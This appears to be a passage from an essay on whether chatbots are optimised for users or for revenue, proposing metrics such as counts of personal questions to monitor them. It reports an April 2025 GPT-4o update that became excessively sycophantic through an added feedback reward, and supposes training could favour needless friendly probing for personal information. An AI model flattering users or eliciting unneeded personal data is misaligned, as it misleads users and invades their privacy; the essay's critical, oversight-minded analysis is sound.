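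OpenAI says it is committed to optimising replies for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Much depends on how the company measures benefit. The length of a conversation doesn't show whether it helped, because four hours could bring relief to someone who is grieving or be spent going over the same quarrel again and again. Asking people the next day whether the conversation had helped would be more informative than asking them to rate each reply.

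Training can also unintentionally encourage the wrong behaviour. *SpecEval* recounts how an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged this. The company's explanation referred to changes meant to make better use of user feedback, including an additional reward signal in training. If people approve of replies that make them feel understood, a similar process could favour warm follow-up questions, whether or not the chatbot needs the answers. Developers could test this conjecture by counting the chatbot's personal questions before and after each round of training.

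Competition may not stop chatbots from asking users for too much personal information. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gave developers who build on its models broad latitude, partly because OpenAI trusted that those who restricted users excessively would be less competitive. Users are likely to notice when a chatbot refuses to help, but they are less likely to object when one asks for too much in a friendly way, as Zhan and colleagues found with their reciprocal chatbot.

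Outsiders can't easily verify a company's promise about what it optimises for, but they could monitor the results. Companies could publish how many personal questions their chatbots ask per conversation and how many replies end with a question, separately for free and paid accounts. If the numbers rose after a company introduced ads, regulators would at least have something specific to ask about, although the rise wouldn't prove a motive, since the users or the model might have changed at the same time.
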